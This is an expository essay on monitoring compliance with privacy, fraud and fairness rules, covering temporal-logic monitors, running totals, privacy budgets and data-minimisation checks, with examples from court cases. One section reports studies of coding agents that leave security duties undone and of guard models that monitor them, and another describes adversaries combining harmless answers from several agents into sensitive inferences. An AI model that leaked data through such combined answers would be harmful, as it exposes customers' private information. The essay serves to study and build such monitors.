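An action can be lawful when it happens and still create a duty that the shop has no lawful way to perform. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) use temporal logic to state rules about passing on personal information, including rules about what must happen afterwards. They separate two standards for an action:

- *Weak compliance*: given what has happened so far, the action breaks none of the policy's present requirements.
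- *Strong compliance*: in addition, some possible future satisfies all the duties that are open after the action.

Suppose the shop's policy has two rules. The first is that the shop must never email anyone who has asked for no further contact. The second, the shop's version of Article 14 of the GDPR, is that when it gets someone's data from another company, it must email that person a privacy notice within 30 days. The agent imports a partner's customer list that includes Ben, who asked the shop last year not to contact him again.

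No rule forbids the import, so it is weakly compliant. But it is not strongly compliant, because it creates a duty to email Ben, which the other rule forbids, so the shop will break one of the two rules whatever it does next.

In the notation for verdicts, with φ now standing for the whole policy, an action a is strongly compliant if, for some continuation σ′, σ followed by a and then σ′ is in φ. Equivalently, a monitor for the whole policy doesn't report "violated" after a. Separate monitors for the two rules would miss the conflict at this point, as they would miss the conflict between the duties to erase and to keep the same invoice.

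A check for strong compliance could block the import of Ben's data. Correcting the policy would be better in this case, since a request to stop marketing shouldn't prevent the shop from sending a legally required notice. Either way, the shop learns about the conflict before it has the data. Chowdhury (2013), a doctoral thesis on privacy policies, points out a related gap in existing compliance checkers. They can report that somebody violated an obligation, but not whether the policy allowed that person to fulfill it.

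Barth and colleagues show that such questions can be answered using standard decision procedures for temporal logic. This doesn't work for every rule in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), because no procedure can decide for every first-order formula whether some trace satisfies it.

Strong compliance is also weaker than a guarantee, because it requires only one possible future in which no rule is broken, and that future may depend on other people. If the shop can erase data only after a customer returns a confirmation form, an erasure request passes the test because the customer might return the form. An enforcer couldn't guarantee the erasure, since it can't make the customer return the form.

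### When everyone complies and the process does not

Duties often pass from one organisation to another. Suppose the policy is that no company may still hold Ana's address 30 days after her erasure request. The shop has shared the address with a mailing company, and each has its own rule:

- The shop must delete its copy and notify the mailing company within 30 days of the request.
- The mailing company must delete its copy within 30 days of the notice.

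The shop deletes its copy and sends the notice on day 30. The mailing company deletes its copy on day 60. Each has followed its own rule, but the last copy is deleted a month later than the policy allows. The mailing company couldn't have noticed the violation, because its log contains the shop's notice but not Ana's request.

Barth, Mitchell, Datta and Sundaram (2007) study this problem in *Privacy and Utility in Business Processes*. They model a process as people in different roles who exchange labelled messages containing personal information, and who each have responsibilities. If the responsibilities are sufficient for the policy, participants who all comply locally produce a process that complies globally. With Rₖ for the set of traces in which participant k does its part, and φ for the policy, the condition is

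R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ ⊆ φ

The two 30-day rules do not meet this condition. The condition holds if the shop has 10 days to delete and notify, and the mailing company has 20 days from the notice, because the two periods then total at most 30 days.

Someone who can see all the rules has to check the condition when the process is designed. After that, each company can monitor its own part. If the condition holds, a breach of the policy means that at least one participant broke its own rule, which helps an auditor afterwards. Each participant still needs to be able to see what its rule depends on. If the shop mislabels Ana's notice as a change of address, the mailing company may follow its rule for the message it received and still keep her data.

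### Duties that coding agents leave undone

The examples so far have explicit rules and deadlines. An AI agent also acquires duties that nobody wrote down in advance, such as deleting a decrypted file after using it. The end of the task then acts as the deadline.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often coding agents neglect such duties. It used SusVibes, a set of software tasks with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure, and counted only runs in which the code worked. For agents using the model GLM-5.3, 80.77% of these runs failed the security tests. The agent left a required action undone in 56.92% of the runs and performed a forbidden one in 30.00%, with some runs showing both problems. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% for required actions left undone and 33.52% for forbidden actions.

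Taken at face value, this means a monitor that caught every forbidden action by GLM-5.3 would still miss more than 60% of its insecure runs. But another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, classified each failure as a forbidden action, a missing action or both, and that choice can be somewhat arbitrary. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but never made the server reject expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count this as a missing action, but one could also say the agent wrote login code that accepts expired sessions, which sounds like a forbidden action.

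These are duties of secure programming, not legal duties. Failing to reject expired sessions might contribute to a breach of the GDPR's security requirements, but the study didn't test that.

Feng and colleagues then built ObligationBench to test whether models can spot missing actions in the record of a finished run. It has 120 runs with a total of 339 unfulfilled duties and 120 with none, all from real attempts at programming and terminal tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol drafted the list of missing duties for each run, and two experienced engineers corrected it. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of the runs.

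| Model | Missing duties found | Runs with a complete and correct list | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% | 20.83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.79% | 9.17% | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% | 4.17% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 5.60% | 0.83% | 16.67% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 21.67% | 10.83% |

Claude Opus 4.8 found the most missing duties of the 14 existing models tested. Qwen3Guard was the best of three existing guard models, which developers train to recognise unsafe content or actions. ObligationGuard, a small model that Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, still missed more than two-fifths of the duties.

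ObligationGuard may lead partly because the same model, GPT-5.6-Sol, generated its training examples, drafted the benchmark's answers and judged whether each model's answers matched them. ObligationGuard could therefore have learned what GPT-5.6-Sol tends to label as a duty. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of the matching decisions, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias in what counts as a duty.

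A second experiment avoids most of this problem because it scores solutions with the SusVibes security tests. Feng and colleagues let an agent using Qwen3.8-27B work on 186 tasks. When the agent first tried to stop, they gave it a list of duties that a guard model had flagged as missed, and let it continue. Without a list, 6.5% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. Telling the agent to recheck its work raised this to 8.1%. A list from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%, and one from ObligationGuard to 15.1%. The share of solutions that worked, secure or not, barely changed.

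The timing of that intervention also matters for legal duties. A check when the agent tries to stop can still get it to delete a file or send a notice, whereas an audit the next day can only report the omission. But a check that waits until the end is more likely to miss duties that arose many actions earlier. For five of the models, Feng and colleagues compared runs by how many actions followed the point where the earliest missing duty arose. The models found an average of 42.82% of the missing duties when at most four actions followed, and 25.48% when more than 16 did.

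A formula-based monitor doesn't have this weakness, because it records each duty when it arises and keeps it until somebody performs it. But it can track only duties that somebody has already written as rules. The shop can write a rule for erasure requests, and could use a guard model to look for duties it didn't foresee.

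## Rules about totals, rates and courses of conduct

A shop that performs every required action can still break the law through a series of actions that would each be lawful alone. Similarly, each of the forty order lookups followed the policy, but together they gave the agent a purchase history it didn't need. Courts in Europe and the United States have had to decide when to add such actions together.

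### Schrems v Meta: all the data, with no time limit

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over its use of his data for targeted advertising on Facebook. Meta collects data about what its users do on Facebook and other companies' websites. The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) explains that a page with a Facebook "like" button sends Meta the page's address and the time of the visit, even if the visitor never clicks it. One visit usually reveals little, but by combining its data, Meta could identify Schrems's interest in topics such as sexual orientation.

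In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU ruled that the principle of data minimisation forbids a social network from targeting advertising by combining, analysing and using all the personal data it obtains, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. The court didn't identify a particular page visit that made the collection excessive.

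PPC Land reported that the principle applies whatever legal basis the company relies on, including consent. A monitor that checks consent before each use could therefore pass every use while the company broke Article 5(1)(c). Schrems's lawyer told Fortune (2024) that Meta could now use only "a small part" of its data pool for advertising, even when users consent. That is the winning side's interpretation, and the court didn't specify a share of the data or a number of months.

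According to the extracts on datenrecht.ch, the court let national judges assess whether a storage period is proportionate, but held that unlimited storage for targeted advertising is always disproportionate. As with the storage rule that had no deadline, no finite trace can prove that storage is unlimited, so a database with no deletion schedule would be better evidence.

If the shop wants a rule that a monitor can check, it has to set the limits itself. It might allow its marketing tool to use only purchases from the last 12 months, excluding medical products. If each record has a date and a product category, even a memoryless check can apply this rule. A court would still have to decide whether 12 months is short enough.

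The Austrian courts never answered that question for Meta. In its final judgment, the Austrian Supreme Court (2025) ordered Meta to stop processing Schrems's data for personalised advertising because Meta had no legal basis for it. That order settled the matter, so the court didn't consider the alleged breach of data minimisation.

### The mosaic theory

American courts have debated a similar problem in cases about police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. The amendment doesn't limit surveillance that doesn't count as one.

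Courts have traditionally examined each step of an investigation separately, which Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the sequential approach. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, the court decides for each act whether it was a search. If no single step was a search, there was no search.

Under the mosaic theory, a series of steps can be a search even if no single step is. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), where the police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the court based its decision on the physical trespass on the car, but five justices supported some form of the mosaic theory in separate opinions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that obtaining seven days of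 a suspect's phone location records was a search. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

In monitoring terms, the sequential approach is a memoryless check. The mosaic theory needs a check with memory, but nobody had said what the memory should contain or where the limit was. Kerr objects to the theory mainly for this reason. Courts would have to decide how long surveillance must last, which methods count towards the total, and whether to combine the work of different officers and investigations. The technology would be obsolete by the time they had decided. Kerr recommends that courts instead rule that certain steps are always searches.

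A reply from the Cato Institute called Kerr's objections forceful but argued that some shift towards the mosaic view would be necessary, because technology makes it easy to monitor people to a degree that used to be too laborious and costly. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, notes that some lower courts accepted the theory after *Carpenter* while others rejected it.

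The newest ruling, the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns a bank robbery in Virginia. The police had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that were near the bank at the time, and they obtained up to two hours of location data for some of them. The government argued that such a short period revealed too little to count as a search. The court disagreed, for three reasons:

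- Two hours can be enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer.
- Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much information the police obtain.
- The police can pick the most useful two hours from a record of everywhere the phone has been.

The court also doubted that anyone could apply a time limit sensibly. If six hours were allowed, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would the allowance double if state and federal police were both investigating?

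Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest extension of *Carpenter*. For phone location data, courts no longer have to consider the total, because even a short request is a search. Kerr recommended this kind of rule, which works like a stricter substitute because the police need a warrant even for short requests that a seven-day threshold would have allowed without one. But the ruling covers only phone location data. A single sighting of a car on a public road is still not a search, so courts may yet have to decide whether thousands of sightings by number-plate cameras amount to one.

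### Keeping a running total

Once somebody has fixed the limit, the period and the actions that count, adding up is easy. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extend MFOTL with operators that calculate sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums. Their opening example is a bank's rule against fraud: nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. In MonPoly's notation, with time counted in whole days, the rule looks like this:

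```
(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,30d] withdraw(u, a)) IMPLIES s <= 10000
```

The part in brackets adds up each user `u`'s withdrawal amounts `a` over the last 31 days, including today, to give a total `s`. The rule requires every user's `s` to be at most 10,000 at every point in the trace.

Suppose a customer makes five withdrawals:

| Day | Withdrawal | Total for the last 31 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
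| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Passes |
| 12 | $3,500 | $7,500 | Passes |
| 20 | $2,000 | $9,500 | Passes |
| 30 | $1,500 | $11,000 | Violation |
| 33 | $2,500 | $9,500 | Passes |

The withdrawal on day 30 is the smallest of the five, and a memoryless check would let it through. A check with memory can block it before the bank pays out. By day 33 the first withdrawal is too old to count, so the total has fallen below the limit again. The rule has to hold at every point, so this later drop doesn't cancel the violation on day 30, and the capped total is therefore a safety property.

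The formula has a trap, however. MFOTL treats the withdrawals in the period as a set, and a set can't contain the same item twice. If the customer withdraws $4,000 every day for 31 days, the set contains only one pair, the customer and $4,000. The formula calculates a total of $4,000 when the customer has taken $124,000. Basin and colleagues solve this by adding each withdrawal's time to the data, so that equal amounts on different days stay separate. Two equal withdrawals at the same moment need something more, such as a transaction number:

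```
(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,30d] withdraw(u, a, id)) IMPLIES s <= 10000
```

To keep the total up to date, the monitor adds each new withdrawal and subtracts each one that becomes too old, so it has to store the recent withdrawals as well as the total. A limit per calendar month would need only the total, which returns to zero on the first of the month, but a customer could then take $10,000 on 31 January and another $10,000 the next day. The Supreme Court's question about when the clock resets arises from the same problem with resets. A sliding period would add the officer's two six-hour requests together, although somebody would still have to choose its length.

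Basin and colleagues tested the $10,000 rule on artificial logs from 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day. Their monitor checked 2,000 days, or roughly five million withdrawals, in 48 seconds. The database program PostgreSQL took 1,650 seconds, while STREAM, a tool for processing continuous data, took 14. The monitor used less than 50 megabytes of memory however long the log was.

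They also wrote more complicated rules. One requires a user's largest withdrawal in the past week to be at most twice the user's average over the past 91 days. Another allows at most five unusually large withdrawals in 31 days. All these rules have fixed numbers and apply at every point, so the monitor can determine whether each one is met as events arrive.

### Structuring: when intent decides

People who know about a cap can arrange their actions to stay under it. US banks must report cash transactions above a threshold, long set at $10,000, and must add together the cash deposits they know a customer made on the same business day. A bank can do this with a running total. But a customer can avoid the report by spreading deposits over several days, which is called structuring. This is a federal crime under 31 U.S.C. 5324 if the customer does it to evade the report.

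Suppose two customers each deposit $9,500 in cash on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. One owns a restaurant and is depositing each day's takings. The other sold a boat for $28,500 in cash and split the money to avoid a report. The bank's log shows the same events for both, but only the boat seller has committed a crime. No check on the deposits alone can classify both customers correctly, even if it remembers earlier deposits.

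*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how much intent can matter. Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. After learning about the reporting rules, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Nobody disputed that he was avoiding the reports, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law at the time also required proof that he knew it was illegal to split transactions this way, a practice called structuring. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to evade the report. Because Ratzlaf used several banks, no single bank's log would have shown the whole pattern.

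The total is still a useful reason to investigate. US banks must report suspected structuring to the authorities, and a monitor can flag customers whose deposits repeatedly fall just below the threshold. The monitor should label these customers "suspicious" and leave people to decide whether they broke the law, since it will flag the restaurant owner too.

The shop's task is easier because it writes its own policy. Suppose refunds above €100 need a manager's approval, and the agent splits a €150 refund into three payments of €50. The shop can require approval whenever the refunds on one order add up to more than €100, without having to determine why the agent split them. A legislature could likewise ban all repeated deposits just below the threshold, but that would criminalize the restaurant owner's deposits too.

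### Ratios that cross a threshold and recover

Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A single rejection rarely reveals it, so courts and regulators often compare how large a share of each group was successful. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for this in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. (An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.)

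Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Group B's selection rate is about 67% of group A's, which is below four-fifths. The employer then considers another 200 applicants and selects half of those from each group.

| Applicants counted | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% |
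| Next 200 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100% |
| All 400 | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 82% |

The overall ratio is now above the threshold, although the employer hasn't reconsidered anyone it rejected in the first round. The withdrawal total also falls when old withdrawals drop out of the period, but the bank's rule applied at every moment, so exceeding the limit once was a violation. The four-fifths guideline normally applies to a whole round of hiring or a whole year, so the result depends on which decisions the period includes.

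While applicants keep coming, later decisions can reverse almost any result. If applications will end at a known point, compliance can be settled then, and sometimes earlier. Suppose that after the first round, only ten more people from group B will apply, and nobody from group A. Selecting all ten would bring group B's rate to 50 of 110, which is 76% of group A's rate, so the employer can no longer reach four-fifths. With 20 more applicants from group B, it still could.

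Requiring the four-fifths ratio after every decision would make the rule checkable at each step but absurdly strict. If the employer first accepted someone from group A and then rejected someone from group B, the ratio would be zero. The ratio is unreliable whenever the numbers are small. If both groups had the same prospects, a gap at least as large as 60 acceptances out of 100 against 40 out of 100 would arise by chance about once in 200 times. With 6 out of 10 against 4 out of 10, the ratio is the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The guidelines warn about small samples.

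*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) takes this uncertainty into account. After each decision a system makes, such as whether to grant a bank loan, the paper's monitor updates an estimate of how differently the system treats two groups. The estimate's margin of error shrinks as decisions accumulate. Each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's experiments. The method assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next event depend only on the current state. That assumption is doubtful for a bank that changes its lending model halfway through the year.

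The monitor reports a number and leaves people to judge what it means. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also changes some of a system's decisions, interfering as little as possible, to keep the difference between groups' results within a chosen limit. Changing decisions for this reason could itself be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than black candidates. The US Supreme Court held that this was discrimination against the candidates who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

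A low ratio does not prove a breach either. An employer can defend a test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. EU law similarly allows a rule that pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A monitor can compute the ratio at every decision, but somebody has to choose the period it covers and consider the justification.

### Privacy budgets

A system can sometimes be designed to cap a cumulative harm from the start. Suppose the shop lets a partner company ask statistical questions about its customers. The partner asks how many customers returned shoes last month and gets 412. It then asks how many customers other than Ana returned shoes and gets 411. Neither answer alone shows whether Ana returned shoes, but together they show that she did.

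Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits what such answers can reveal by adding random noise. Let M be the program that answers a query, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such D and D′ and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, no answer is more than about 1.11 times as likely with Ana's data as without them. For a simple count, the shop can achieve this by adding noise that typically shifts the answer by about 14. The partner might then get answers of 398 and 420 to the two questions, which reveal very little about Ana.

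The noise isn't enough if the partner can repeat its questions. Averaging 10,000 answers with fresh noise would bring the typical error down from 14 to about 0.14, and the partner could read off the exact number. The shop therefore needs a limit on the series. The values of ε add up: if two queries have ε₁ and ε₂, answering both is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The shop can set a total budget of 1 and run this check before each answer:

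1. Add the new query's ε to the sum already spent on the same data.
2. If the result is at most 1, answer the query and store the new sum.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

At 0.1 per query, the partner gets ten answers. The shop refuses the eleventh query, even if it is identical to the first. Any combination of the ten answers is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with Ana's data as without it.

This result is unusual for a rule that compares runs. The definition of differential privacy compares what the program would do with two different databases, so nobody can tell from a single trace whether the shop complies. But somebody can prove before the system starts how much each type of query can reveal. After that, the monitor only has to keep a running total.

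The budget must not refill while the partner can keep the old answers and the shop uses the same data. With a new budget of 1 every month, the total after a year would be 12, and the limit of 2.7 would rise to more than 160,000, which is hardly a guarantee. Simple addition overstates the loss in a long series of queries. For 100 queries at 0.1 each, it gives 10, while a more careful calculation gives about 6.3 if the shop accepts an allowance of one in a million for the guarantee to fail. A monitor that only adds will therefore refuse some queries it could safely answer.

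The theory doesn't determine how large the budget should be. The US Census Bureau chose a total budget of 19.61 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census, far more than the shop's 1, because it wanted detailed figures for small areas. A shop that stays within its budget hasn't shown that the budget it chose satisfies the GDPR.

### Harmless answers from several agents

Differential privacy works for queries with a calculated ε. An AI agent that answers in ordinary sentences has no such figure for each reply, but its replies can also reveal more together than they do separately. One of the shop's agents might confirm that an order went to a clinic's address, and another that the customer asked for discreet packaging. Someone who already knows who placed the order could then guess something about that customer's health.

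Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied this problem in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In their tests, an adversary questioned several language-model agents and tried to combine their answers, each harmless alone, into something sensitive. The tests also included combinations that revealed nothing sensitive, because otherwise an agent that refused every question would have got a perfect score.

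Agents asked to reason step by step before replying blocked only about 39% of the sensitive combinations. Agents asked to consider what the questioner might be trying to work out blocked up to 97%, but also failed at more of the harmless tasks. Agents that pooled what they had been asked and voted on whether to answer struck the best balance between protecting secrets and completing harmless tasks, with a combined score of 79.8%.

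The pooled record works something like a check with memory, because each agent can take into account what the others have disclosed. But the decision still depends on a model's guess about what somebody could infer, so it provides no guarantee comparable to that of a privacy budget.

The shop doesn't need to guess about combinations it can list in advance. For example, postcode, date of birth and sex together can identify a large share of people. A monitor can record which of the three each recipient has received from any agent, and block the third. It would miss combinations that nobody listed, and a recipient who used two accounts could still collect all three.

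## Data minimisation: why one run is not enough

Checking a rule about totals means adding up what the shop's agent did, but checking data minimisation also means considering what the agent could have done instead. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is "necessary" for the purpose. Under Recital 39, a controller should process personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means".

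Suppose the agent reads a customer's date of birth and then refunds a pair of shoes. The date was unnecessary if the agent could have made the same refund without it. But the trace records only the run in which the agent had the date, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise.

### Collected but never used

Arfelt and colleagues tried a rule that looks only at what did happen. It requires the controller to use, sooner or later, everything it collects:

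```
collect(data, item, d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY use(data, item, d)
```

They point out two problems with it themselves. First, an airline may ask passengers on long flights for an emergency contact, to use only if there is an accident. On almost every flight, the airline collects the contact and later deletes it unused, which is sensible but breaks the rule. Second, as with the storage rule, no finite trace can violate the formula unless it includes a deadline. Adding one would solve that, but the monitor would then report a violation for every uneventful flight.

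The formula is also too lenient, because any use satisfies it. If the agent copies the customer's date of birth into a note about the refund, it has used the date without needing it.

### Defining need by results

Antignac, Sands and Schneider (2016), in *Data Minimisation*, show how far apart use and need can be, with a program like this:

```
input(a, b, c)
result := 0
if (b == b) then result := a + c - c
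output(result)
```

The program uses all three inputs, but its output is always `a` because the condition on `b` is always true and `c` cancels out. If `b` and `c` were personal data, the person could send any two fixed numbers instead and get the same result.

Antignac and colleagues therefore define need by what a program returns, not by which inputs appear in its code. They assume that the program embodies the purpose of the data collection. Let p be the program, which turns each input x into an output p(x). A *minimiser* m is a second program that runs first, on the person's side, and replaces x with m(x). It has to meet two conditions for every x:

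- p(m(x)) = p(x), so the result stays the same;
- m(m(x)) = m(x), so m removes everything it is going to remove in one pass.

A program that changes nothing meets both conditions, so the definition needs a way to compare minimisers. One minimiser reveals no more than another if it merges at least the inputs that the other merges. A *best minimiser* reveals no more than any other minimiser for the same program. Antignac and colleagues prove that m is best exactly when p returns a different output for each value that m can send.

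Every program has a best minimiser. It groups all the inputs that lead to the same output and always sends the same member of each group. The shop's refund rule has two groups, purchases less than thirty days old and older ones, so its best minimiser sends one of two values instead of the actual date. But no procedure can find the groups for every program.

Antignac and colleagues prove that a best minimiser also protects against secret reuse. If the controller runs a hidden second program on the same data, perhaps to build advertising profiles, that program can't reveal anything about the person that the output of p doesn't already reveal.

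The definition's weakness is its assumption that the program outputs only what the purpose requires. A program that prints its input returns a different output for every input, so by this definition it collects nothing unnecessary. If the shop's refund tool printed each customer's date of birth on the receipt, the date would count as needed. Someone still has to judge whether the purpose requires that output.

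### The benefits program

Pinisetty and colleagues turn this definition into something a monitor can check. Their example, which they take from Antignac and colleagues, is a program that decides whether an employee gets a benefit:

```
input(salary)
benefits := (salary < 10000)
output(benefits)
```

Salaries range from $0 to $100,000. The program collects the exact salary, but it only needs to determine whether the salary is below $10,000. A best minimiser could send 0 for everyone below that amount and 10,000 for everyone else.

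The monitor has access to each salary the program receives and each answer it returns, but not to the code. It looks for two different salaries with the same answer.

| Run | Salary | Benefit | Verdict on all runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Yes | Undecided |
| 2 | 11,000 | No | Undecided |
| 3 | 6,500 | Yes | Violated |

The first two runs don't show whether the program collects more data than it needs, because a program that needed the exact salary could have given the same two answers. The third run shows that it does, because the employee on $6,500 could have sent 5,000 and still got the benefit. Any other new salary would also have shown this, since the program has only two possible answers and both had already appeared.

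The verdict is permanent, because no later run can undo the match between runs 1 and 3. It applies to the program, not to the third employee, whose data were no more excessive than the first employee's. Even if the monitor blocked run 3, the program would already have collected an exact salary in run 1.

The verdict "satisfied" is much harder to reach, because the monitor must first see every possible input, each with a different output. With salaries in whole dollars, the benefits program has 100,001 possible inputs, and a live monitor is very unlikely to see them all. It may not find a violation either, for instance if the same two employees apply every month on unchanged salaries.

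The monitor also can't distinguish the program from whatever filters its inputs. If the employees' own software replaces each salary with 0 or 10,000 before sending it, the monitor receives only two distinct inputs, each with a different output, and never reaches a verdict. Pinisetty and colleagues observed this when they ran the program with a minimiser filtering its inputs. The combined system collects only what it needs, so the monitor hasn't missed a violation, but it can't certify the system either.

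Testing before release avoids this if the set of possible inputs is finite. A tester feeds the program every possible input, so the monitor always reaches a definite verdict. The test also produces a minimiser by grouping the inputs by output. For salaries from 1 to 30,000, Pinisetty and colleagues' tool found two groups, with the boundary at 10,000.

All of this assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same input and that one run doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions may fail for an AI agent. If it refunds one customer and refuses another, the cause could be the difference in their data or chance.

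### Data from several sources

Comparing outputs gets harder when the data come from people or organisations that can't see each other's data. Pinisetty and colleagues give a second version of the benefits program, which grants the benefit to anyone who earns less than $10,000 or is over 60. Suppose the employer supplies the salary and a public register supplies the age. For a 61-year-old, the salary makes no difference. But the employer doesn't know the employee's age, so it always has to send some information about the salary.

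Antignac and colleagues' definition for several sources allows for this. Each source may distinguish between two values if the difference could change the result for some input the other sources might send. A salary of $9,000 must remain distinguishable from one of $15,000 because the difference decides the result for a 45-year-old, but $11,000 need not be distinguishable from $12,000 because both give the same result at every age.

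To prove a violation of this rule, a monitor has to show that *no* combination of the other inputs would have made the outputs differ, and finding two matching outputs doesn't show that. Pinisetty and colleagues propose a stricter rule that a monitor can check, which requires the outputs to differ whenever two runs differ in only one input. However, this rule produces false alarms. If the program grants the benefit to two 61-year-olds, one on $9,000 and one on $15,000, the monitor reports a violation, although the employer was right to distinguish between those salaries.

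### Rules that require another run to exist

A theorem by Stucki and colleagues shows how general this difficulty is. It covers rules of the form

∀π ∃π′ □F(π, π′)

This means that for every run π there is a run π′ such that F holds between the two at every moment. F compares the state of one run with the state of the other at the same moment. The theorem says that such a rule is not monitorable exactly when two conditions hold:

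- some state doesn't match itself under F, so a run can't always serve as its own partner;
- every state has at least one state that matches it.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that is close to data minimisation. A messaging app must keep its user's address book secret. For every run of the app, there must be a run with an empty address book in which an observer sees the same output, so the app could have behaved the same way without the contacts. A state with contacts doesn't match itself, because its match must have an empty address book. Every state has a match, which is the state with the same output and an empty address book. So both conditions hold.

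The proof imagines two futures. Suppose a monitor has watched any finite number of runs, all of which may still continue.

1. The app goes on to produce every conceivable run. Every run then has a partner somewhere among them, and the rule holds.
2. Every run, including those already watched, reaches a moment at which the address book contains a contact. Then no run keeps an empty address book throughout, so no run has a partner, and the rule is broken.

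Both futures are consistent with everything the monitor has observed, so the verdict is undecided and would remain so after a million more runs.

The conditions are also needed. If every state matched itself, each run would be its own partner and the rule would always hold. If some state had no match, a single run that reached it would permanently violate the rule.

The theorem doesn't apply to the one-source benefits program because its rule covers every pair of runs without requiring any other run to exist, so two runs are enough to violate the rule. The rule for several sources does require further runs to exist, and Stucki and colleagues prove separately that a monitor without access to the code can't decide whether a program satisfies it unless the number of possible inputs is finite.

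The theorem also depends on the possibility that more runs may arrive, so Finkbeiner and colleagues recommend limiting their number. If an auditor stops collecting after 1,000 runs, they can check whether each run has a partner among them. But if a partner is missing, the auditor learns only that nobody happened to use the app with an empty address book, not that the app would have behaved differently.

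The shop could learn more by deliberately producing the missing runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues mention a technique that runs several copies of a program side by side with different secret inputs. Similarly, the shop could replay a refund in a test environment with the date of birth removed. If the agent reaches the same decision in repeated replays, that is good evidence that it didn't need the date.

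### Reading the program as well as watching it

Stucki and colleagues address this by giving the monitor access to the program's code. A monitor that only watches has to allow for any future run, including ones the program could never produce. By analysing the code as well, it can rule those out. For example, if a program takes two numbers and always returns the first, the monitor can tell from the code that the second number will never affect the output.

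They built a monitor called minion that works this way on programs in the language Java. Their main example calculates the fee for a trip on a toll road with three stations. Driving costs more in the daytime, from hour 9 to hour 17, and vehicles with more than two passengers get 20% off. The monitor receives these two trips:

| Hour at station 1 | Hour at station 2 | Hour at station 3 | Passengers | Fee |
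|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 770 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 616 |

The fees differ, so comparing outputs reveals nothing. minion still reports a violation after the second trip, in three steps:

1. Before the monitoring starts, it works through every path in the code and writes down, as a logical formula, how the fee depends on the inputs.
2. It takes two values that the same source has sent, such as hours 20 and 2 from station 1.
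3. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, whether any choice of the other inputs would give these two hours different fees.

The solver finds no such choice, because both hours fall in the cheaper period. Station 1 could have sent "night" instead of the hour.

Stucki and colleagues tested minion on four small programs, using sets of 100 runs. The table shows average times on a laptop for three of the programs. For the last column, a minimiser at each source had already reduced the data.

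| Program | Analysing the code | Raw data | Minimised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll fee, three stations | 30.9 s | Violated, 0.6 s | Undecided, 51.2 s |
| Toll fee, two stations | 9.2 s | Violated, 0.4 s | Undecided, 17.3 s |
| Credit application | 1.8 s | Violated, 0.5 s | Undecided, 19.2 s |

The fourth program, for a loyalty scheme, also produced a violation on raw data, in 0.4 seconds. minion never reports "satisfied", because no finite set of runs can prove that a program with several sources needs everything it collects when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

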